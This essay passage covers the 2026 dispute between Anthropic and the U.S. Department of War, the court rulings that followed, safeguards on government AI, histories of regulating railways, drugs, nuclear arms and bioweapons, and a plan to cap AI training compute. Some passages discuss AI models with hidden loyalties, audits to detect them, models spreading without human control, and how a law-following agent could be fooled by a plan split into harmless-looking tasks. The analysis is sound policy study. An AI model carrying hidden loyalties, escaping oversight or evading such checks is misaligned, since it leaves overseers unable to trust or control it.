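In 2026 the American government came into conflict with Anthropic, an AI company, over how the state could use the company's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

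That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

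Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

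The government argued that a supplier it could not trust might alter or disable a model during a military operation. It also argued that the elected president and his appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this position for the America First Policy Institute. In his view, a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The argument has some force because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive.

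Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also showed that it could not see what the department asked Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. The restrictions on these two uses were therefore promises in a contract, which the department could have broken without the company noticing.

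Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one |
| Government actions reviewed | The president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and a designation under a military procurement law | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law |
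| Main reasoning | The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute | The department had enough reason to see a national security risk |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could cut a critic off from the whole government and from private customers who worked with the military.

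The appeals court gave much more weight to the government's judgement. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the government suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's distrust could be reason enough. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their ruling that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion.

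That reasoning could justify excluding almost any AI supplier, because every large model is somewhat unpredictable and a government can always say it lacks trust. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complained of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

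The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The dispute is mixed evidence about the power of the state. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet the president's order gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model. The government still needed Anthropic, but the company could not block any particular use, because Hegseth could turn to suppliers that had "never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of its break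 with Anthropic.

### The power to punish a supplier

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that policymakers have moved quickly to regulate AI companies, while the government's own power to sanction those companies faces few clear limits. He considers rules for the government equally urgent, because officials could use that power against constitutionally protected speech.

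"Few clear limits" describes the legal position well. The California court found limits in the rights to free speech and fair process, but within a month another court let the department exclude the same company under another law. A company's lawyers could not have predicted which view would prevail.

A government can also apply pressure without a formal sanction. The Cato Institute (2026) made this point in June about proposals for AI companies to give the government shares voluntarily. A company whose contracts, competition cases and data centres depend on the government cannot bargain with it as it would with an ordinary investor. In Tilly's terms, the company's consent would mean little because the company could not safely refuse.

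Londoño's argument does not show that the state should give up its sanctions, because an inspectorate that could never cancel a contract or impose a fine would be useless against a dangerous company. But the law can make it harder to use safety penalties to punish criticism. The military procurement law already requires the defence secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered, so a court could at least identify the failure.

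### Why a weaker state might not be safer

The most direct reply to the case against the capable state is that others would still have advanced AI if the state gave it up. A government without these systems could not inspect the companies that kept them, and might not be able to defend its own computers. Keeping the state weak would protect citizens from officials but expose them to anyone else with enough chips to run advanced AI. In the weak states Tilly describes, people often suffered more violence from armed groups than from the government.

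Surveillance also does not control anyone by itself. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, and its follow-up was slow and inconsistent. Governments that buy powerful AI may waste much of it in the same way. This reply becomes weaker as AI takes over the follow-up too, because the argument is partly that AI will replace slow and half-hearted officials.

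A third reply is that citizens can use AI against officials. A newspaper could search a million pages of contracts for signs of bribery, and a small charity could draft a legal challenge that only a large firm could once afford. This would help most where courts and newspapers are still free. In a country like Kazakhstan under Nazarbayev, the police could target a charity for exposing a crime.

On balance, the case against the capable state is strong as a warning about using AI to replace people who can refuse unlawful orders. It is much weaker as an argument for keeping the state ignorant of AI, since a tax office could use AI to read accounts without the state giving AI control of the army. The danger is greatest in policing, the armed forces, elections and the secret services.

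### What the safeguards need

One remedy, which Cotra also favours, is to build refusal into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break important laws, especially core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The proposal concerns future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. If the training worked, the uniformity that makes copies dangerous would become an advantage, because every copy in the twenty posts would refuse an unlawful order.

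For this to work, the agent has to know enough to recognise a crime. A minister could divide an illegal plan into harmless-looking tasks, or tell the agent that a real operation was an exercise. The training also has to persist through later changes, and officials must not be able to replace the agent with a more obedient one. Above all, the law has to forbid the abuse. Putin ended the direct election of Russia's governors through legislation, and a law-following system would have helped him. Anthropic had a similar fear about surveillance, since the department had asked only for lawful uses. Even where a law exists, an agent may not know what it requires, as the two conflicting rulings on Anthropic's exclusion suggest.

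Another safeguard is to divide control over AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their strongest systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose an army acts only when two models both approve, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both models are compromised is one in 400. In practice the risks would be somewhat related, because AI companies hire each other's staff and sometimes train models on each other's outputs.

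An extra supplier adds a possible refusal if the army needs approval from every model, but if any one model will do, it gives officials another chance to find one that complies, as the department did when Anthropic refused. Requiring every model's approval would also slow legitimate operations, so commanders would press for exceptions in emergencies, when the safeguard would matter most. If a parliament and the courts had AI as good as the executive's, they could check the executive's claims, though it might still withhold the information they needed.

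Independent audits could look for hidden loyalties before a model enters service. Auditors would need access to the model and its training records, and neither the company nor the president should be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. They might still miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances, and Bullock and colleagues describe methods for examining a model's inner workings as promising but immature. Secrecy is another obstacle. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño criticised a White House testing scheme as voluntary, open only to invited companies and unpublished, so the public could not know what the government had tested or found. Publishing everything would expose military secrets, but a legislature could require auditors to report serious failures to a committee that included the opposition.

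Judicial review needs a plaintiff who knows about the abuse, a judge willing to question a claim of national security, and enough time. Anthropic was unusually well placed because the government announced its measures on social media, the company could afford good lawyers, and it obtained a temporary order from the California court within three weeks of suing. A citizen whose messages an AI system reads in secret has no announcement to challenge. The Washington ruling also suggests that judges may defer to the executive in wartime, when governments have most reason to expand military AI.

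A court also depends on officials to carry out its decisions. If a judge orders a police force to stop monitoring a lawful protest group, the people running the surveillance system can turn it off even if the president objects. If AI runs the system, the order will have the same effect only if the AI obeys courts as well as its commanders, and if someone outside the police can check that the monitoring has stopped.

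## How far capable states have restrained powerful technologies before

Governments had to learn how to inspect and compel the owners of powerful technologies long before AI. The table compares four attempts.

| Technology | What officials could see | Whom they could compel | Who oversaw the officials | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways (United States, from 1887) | Published rates and, from 1906, standardised company accounts | Railway companies, but only through the courts until 1906 | Congress and federal courts | Courts blocked the early orders, and the agency later sheltered the industry from competition |
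| Medicines (United States, from 1938) | Companies' test results and, from 1962, their plans for human trials | Any company that wanted to sell a new drug | Congress, courts, doctors and scientists | Some dangers appeared only after approval, and some useful drugs arrived late |
| Nuclear technology (United States, from 1946) | Nearly everything at home and, from the 1990s, declared sites in the former Soviet Union | Anyone at home, but foreign states only by agreement | A committee of Congress, often in secret | The agency promoted the industry it regulated, and the president gained sole power to launch weapons |
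| Biological weapons (worldwide, from 1972) | Only what each state chose to disclose | Nobody | Nobody | The Soviet Union built a huge secret programme |

### Railways

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to stop railways from exploiting customers who had no other way to move their goods. Railways gave secret rebates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, and often charged more for a short trip where they had no competitors than for a longer one where they did. The law required railways to charge reasonable rates and publish them. But if a railway ignored one of the commission's orders, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it.

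The courts often re-examined the facts of cases brought before the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and accepted evidence that the railways had kept from it. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set future rates. The railways won 15 of the 16 ICC cases the Court decided by 1905. Like the outside evaluators at Anthropic, the early commission could not penalise the companies it examined.

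The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum railway rate after a complaint. Its orders now took effect without a court's approval, so a railway had to obey or sue, and it could be fined $5,000 for each day it disobeyed. The act also made every railway keep its accounts in a form the commission chose, banned any other set of books, and let the commission's examiners inspect the accounts. Like Sweden's land registers, the accounts gave officials a way to check what people told them.

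Historians disagree about whom the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, served. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to act for the industry it is supposed to control. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, expected it as early as 1892. He advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway leaders had wanted federal regulation from the start, to end price wars they could not stop themselves. Albro Martin replied in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission had refused the railways the higher rates they needed and so deprived them of investment.

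Each account of the Interstate Commerce Commission fits a different period. The commission refused the large rate increases that railways requested in 1910, which a captured agency would probably not have done. But in 1920 Congress let it set minimum as well as maximum rates, and in 1935 Congress put road haulage under it too, so it could protect railways from cheaper lorries. The power over prices that had made the commission effective also gave the railways a reason to capture it. Huntington, who later made the case for putting political order first, argued in 1952 that the commission had come to depend on the railways for political support.

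### Medicines

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and the product contained none. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made, and those six gallons caused the deaths.

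Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, found the evidence poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. By the time Merrell withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

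Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, could block the sale of thalidomide but could not stop Merrell from experimenting with it. The company had already given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and the law did not require it to tell the FDA first. The 1962 amendments required companies to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and to prove through well-controlled studies that the drug worked. They also required the FDA's approval before a company could sell a drug, whereas previously a company could start selling if the FDA did not object.

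These laws do not fully explain why drug companies obeyed such a small agency. Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and Power*, argues that the FDA's reputation was its main source of power and also limited what it could do. Doctors, scientists, politicians and the public judged the agency by different standards. Its handling of thalidomide impressed all of them, so a company that fought the FDA in public risked looking careless about patients. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that most people believe the agency "generally 'gets it right'".

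Expertise also let the FDA decide what counted as proof. Its reviewers helped establish the now familiar sequence of trials, from small safety tests to large comparisons with a placebo or another treatment. Drug companies planned years of research around the questions they expected the agency to ask.

*Regulating by Repute*, a law review article on Carpenter's book, treats its history as an answer to the belief that industries easily capture their regulators. Other reviewers have doubts. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators, and Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes officials who had "entrenched and extended their own power". An agency that cares about its reputation will also worry more about approving a dangerous drug than about delaying a good one, because the harm from a bad approval is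 easier for people to see. Few of the people who die during a delay will know that the drug could have saved them.

Delaying new drugs had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments, although the fall had begun earlier and other countries saw declines too. The FDA also had less information about drugs once they were on sale. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress did not give the FDA broad power to order new safety studies of approved drugs until 2007.

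### Nuclear power

Congress controlled nuclear technology through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The commission could lend small amounts of the material to researchers but had to take it back from anyone who broke its safety rules. It could also search private land for uranium deposits but needed the owner's consent to explore them.

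In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power plants. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, attributes the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to fear of losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union, since the United States had no immediate need for the electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that "unnecessary regulation" would stop the industry from getting started.

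In 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public, but the AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Neither the AEC nor the congressional committee that oversaw it was responsible only for safety. The committee objected to how the AEC had handled the permit, but the committee's Democratic majority had been pressing for faster construction. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

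By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had so many critics that Congress abolished it and gave responsibility for nuclear safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At the time, inspectors worked from regional offices and, according to *Is It Working*, an early government review, spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites. After a trial, the NRC began to station inspectors permanently at the plants. Each plant has at least two, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*. They read operators' logs, watch repairs and hear employees' safety concerns.

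These inspectors walk around without an escort and fetch documents themselves, so managers cannot choose what they see. Congress worried that they would come to identify with the people they met every day. The NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff and reassigns them after at most seven years. Specialists visit to inspect areas, such as fire protection, that a resident inspector may not know well.

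Resident inspectors did not prevent every accident. In March 1979, soon after the programme began, half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. There was no major release of dangerous radiation. According to its *History*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then paid much more attention to operator training and small equipment failures. American plants have not had a comparable accident since, although better engineering and the industry's fear of another one also contributed.

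A regulator can lose capacity as well as gain it. *Nuclear Power* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. In 2024 Congress gave the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but two years later it had used only the power to award bonuses, which it gave to 18 people. At the same time, it was rewriting 47 regulations under a presidential order. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reported that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its independence but said that the demand for electricity required regulators to license reactors faster. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats asked whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of the changes on safety.

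### Counting another country's missiles

The United States could not force the Soviet Union to open its missile factories to inspectors, so it had to offer the same access to its own sites. The two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, and inspections began after it took effect in December 1994. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken on its obligations.

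The two sides could check the results of one verification method against another. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), they exchanged lists of weapons and sites, agreed not to hide them from satellites, and shared the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open at chosen bases. The treaty also provided for twelve types of inspection and exhibition. If a satellite photographed a launcher missing from the lists, the other country would have to explain it.

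Mobile missiles were the hardest to count, so inspectors watched the factories that assembled them. Up to 30 American monitors could stay at the gates of a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, to look at and measure every vehicle that left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the Former Soviet Union* lists more than sixty sites that the former Soviet states declared for inspection. Both sides could also search certain undeclared sites for hidden missile assembly.

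This arrangement worked as long as both governments wanted it. Its successor, New START, covered 35 Russian sites and dropped the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Verification of New START*). Russia suspended participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without an agreed limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). A source told Kommersant six months later that they were not even negotiating (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

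### Secrecy and the power to launch

This control weakened American citizens' own control over the state. The 1946 act made nearly all knowledge about nuclear weapons and fissionable material "restricted data" unless the commission cleared it for publication. Anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Voters and journalists therefore could not easily check what the government was doing with the most destructive technology in the world.

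Wills (2010), in *Bomb Power*, traces much of the modern presidency to the secrecy around the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent vast sums without normal approval from Congress, spied on people at home and gave its head, General Leslie Groves, extraordinary freedom. Presidents had given up most of their emergency powers after earlier wars, but Wills argues that they kept them after the Second World War because the bomb made the emergency permanent. Officials could also dismiss critics for not having seen the secret evidence. In 1990, when a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised the Senate to give sanctions against Iraq more time, the secretary of state replied that the admiral no longer had access to the cables.

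Wills takes the argument too far. *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'* lists factual errors in the book's first 26 pages alone. Coffey, in a review of *Bomb Power*, complains that Wills makes one cause explain everything, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark that war by its nature strengthens the executive. Congress also knew more than Wills suggests, because officials told a few of its leaders about the project in 1944, and those leaders helped hide the money. This is hardly a defence of the system, since they could not tell the other members what they were voting for.

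The evidence is strongest on the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains that this power rests largely on policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. The president may consult advisers but does not need their agreement or that of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the military must carry out the order. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether it is unlawful.

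The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. In her account, the American constitution allowed war only if Congress declared it and large numbers of citizens agreed to fight. She mentions the 250,000 soldiers who deserted from the Confederate army, and Winston Churchill's complaint after the First World War that British soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. Nuclear weapons let a few people kill millions without soldiers' consent. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) describes nine occasions on which presidents considered using them or came close to nuclear war. Scarry says the public knew about only one at the time and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

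Business Standard's *Absolute power* challenges Scarry's history, objecting that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago, and American troops had fought many undeclared campaigns before 1945, including in Haiti and Nicaragua. Her point about soldiers is harder to answer, because the bomb did remove the check she describes. The usual defence of sole authority, that nobody could consult Congress while enemy missiles were in the air, applies only to retaliation. A president who wanted to strike first would usually have time to ask Congress, but American law does not require it.

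The United States has succeeded in keeping nuclear weapons from American companies and private groups. It failed in another sense by giving the president alone the power to use them, which is close to what Tilly feared from a very strong state. Elections continued, and so did ordinary politics on most other subjects.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing or stockpiling them. The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

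The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and a team of American and Russian researchers then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

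The highly capable Soviet state used its capacity to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspections might not have caught it, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and its staff can quickly remove the evidence. The convention still has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching violators.

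### Restrained, or merely unwanted?

Four cases are too few to tell how often restraint works, and people tend to choose famous ones. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 candidates for technologies that people abandoned, delayed or never built, though he says that many need much more study. His *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a plan by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

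Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. For example, countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten countries have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. On these figures, about seven in ten programmes ended without a bomb.

The historical record can also make restraint look more common than it was, because successful cheating stays hidden. In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention could have been listed as a success, because few outsiders knew that the Soviet agency Biopreparat was developing biological weapons. Some programmes that now appear to have been abandoned may have continued in secret.

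It is also hard to tell whether anyone wanted the technology enough for a rule to matter. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons may not be an example of restraint, because his generals considered them unreliable and already had nuclear weapons. Teller's bomb would have been far too large for any sensible military purpose. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the limits of batteries may explain it equally well. He accepts that motives are hard to establish, and argues that people too readily assume an abandoned technology would never have worked.

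Better evidence of restraint comes from cases in which a rule or another state stopped someone who had the means and the desire to go ahead. Merrell had a finished drug and a market waiting for it when Kelsey, at the FDA, refused to approve it. In the 1970s South Korea's Park Chung-hee wanted a nuclear weapon and tried to buy a French plant that could have supplied the plutonium, but he gave up the purchase under heavy American pressure. Medicines offer the clearest evidence of this kind, because companies have kept bringing the FDA drugs they badly wanted to sell. Railways are another example, since they fought the ICC in court for years. The evidence from nuclear programmes is mixed, because many governments that gave up had allies to protect them or had never got very far.

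### What carries over to software

Counting works best for large objects. The monitors at Votkinsk could rely on measuring every vehicle because no one could carry a missile out of the factory by hand. A trained AI model is a file, which an employee could carry out on a few small drives or send abroad over the internet. Officials would find it easier to count the chips and data centres that companies need to train the largest models.

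Secrecy would also protect AI less than it protected the bomb. Soviet spies had stolen important parts of the American bomb design by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, partly because it first had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model has the finished product and can use it as soon as they have enough chips to run it.

A recall is possible only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. It can then cut off every customer at once, which is easier than tracking down 240 gallons of medicine across the country. Once the company publishes the model for people to download, neither the company nor the government can get all the copies back.

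The FDA's method would only partly suit AI. It relies on companies wanting to sell their products, but an AI company may keep its best model for internal use. The 1962 rule on human trials is a closer precedent than the rule on sales, because it made companies tell the state before they began a dangerous experiment. Approval of an AI model would also go out of date sooner, because a company can retrain the model the week after a test, whereas every pill of an approved drug has the same chemistry.

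Many lessons from regulating earlier technologies have little to do with how easy those technologies were to copy. Congress could require AI companies to keep records in a standard form, as it did with railways, or treat an application as refused unless the agency approves it. It could also separate the people who promote the industry from those who inspect it, and rotate inspectors before they grow too close to the companies they inspect. These rules work only on companies that regulators can find and penalize, so they would bind the few that can train the most capable models but not someone who had downloaded a copy of one.

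Maas doubts that AI has the features that made some technologies easy to give up. Some abandoned projects needed long development, with uncertain results and nothing to sell along the way. Others belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies sell useful products at every stage, and if one stops, others can continue. The public may also like the products too much to want a ban.

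Of the four cases, biological weapons are the most like software, because microbes copy themselves and the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes. They also have the worst record of control. But the comparison is less discouraging for the largest AI models, which still require huge data centres, than for smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

The United States also had many years to correct its regulatory mistakes. Congress took 19 years to give the Interstate Commerce Commission power to enforce its decisions, 24 years to make drug companies prove that their products worked, and 20 years to separate the promotion of civilian nuclear power from its regulation. Railways changed slowly enough that a late law could still address the original problem. If correcting an AI law took 20 years, the correction would apply to systems that the original law's authors had never seen.

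## What restraining advanced AI would demand, and what governments have today

A government that wanted to stop or slow the development of advanced AI would have to find out who was training large models and be able to make them stop. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what this would require and how governments could lose the ability to do it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. His paper argues more modestly that governments should keep the option of a halt in case they later need it.

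### A ban on the largest training runs

Barnett's plan starts with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. States would do five things:

1. Prohibit any training run above the threshold.
2. Gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and check that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training.
3. Track the production of AI chips, so that new ones go only to those data centres.
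4. Restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on making general-purpose models more capable or on splitting a training run between many sites.
5. Let other states verify all of this, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for missiles under START, because no government will hold back for long if it suspects a rival of cheating.

The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run the finished model. People could go on using today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

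Anthropic's models were already speeding up the company's own research in 2026, so they may be closer to that line than he assumes. If a model now in use crossed it, governments would also have to monitor inference (the running of trained models) on clusters of only a few chips, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

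| Group | What could happen | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; someone defeats the monitoring | The first two with difficulty; defeated monitoring can be repaired |
| The threshold | Developers split training between small clusters; algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute; limits on research fail | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new methods; difficult for the others |
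| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; a model spreads and runs without human help | Almost impossible in all three cases |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations; relations between the great powers change | Difficult for dependence and great-power relations; the rest are reversible |

Tracking chips is feasible for now because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. But the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. In a hypothetical world with 10 million AI chips, governments that tracked 99 per cent of them would miss 100,000, enough to train a frontier model if their owners could use them together. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and a state that expects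 a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve knowledge or copies. Researchers who have learned to train a model with less computing will not forget how. A company that deletes a dangerous model cannot prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy, partly because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

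He rates most of the political obstacles as reversible, since a government can change its mind about inspections, though it may not. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Trump on why he did not want to go further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The leading country gives up more under a shared limit, and its rival may suspect it of designing the limit to keep the rival behind.

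The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be dangerous. He concludes that governments should act early, which is good advice for measures that impose a light burden, such as a register of large chip clusters. The argument is weaker for heavier measures, because not knowing where the danger starts could justify almost any restriction at almost any time.

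### A threshold that loses its force

The threshold itself may be the weakest part of the plan, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the difficulty of the test, *D*:

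score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models share some tests, the method can compare two models that have none in common. Researchers used it to estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell roughly sixfold each year.

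At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, after one year. The table continues the calculation. Its last column assumes a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, achieves in practice.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
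|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 22 |

To keep a particular capability out of reach, a government would have to monitor large data centres in the first year and small server rooms by the fourth. Cheaper hardware would make this harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would divide the cost of a given capability by nearly eight every year (6 × 1.3 = 7.8).

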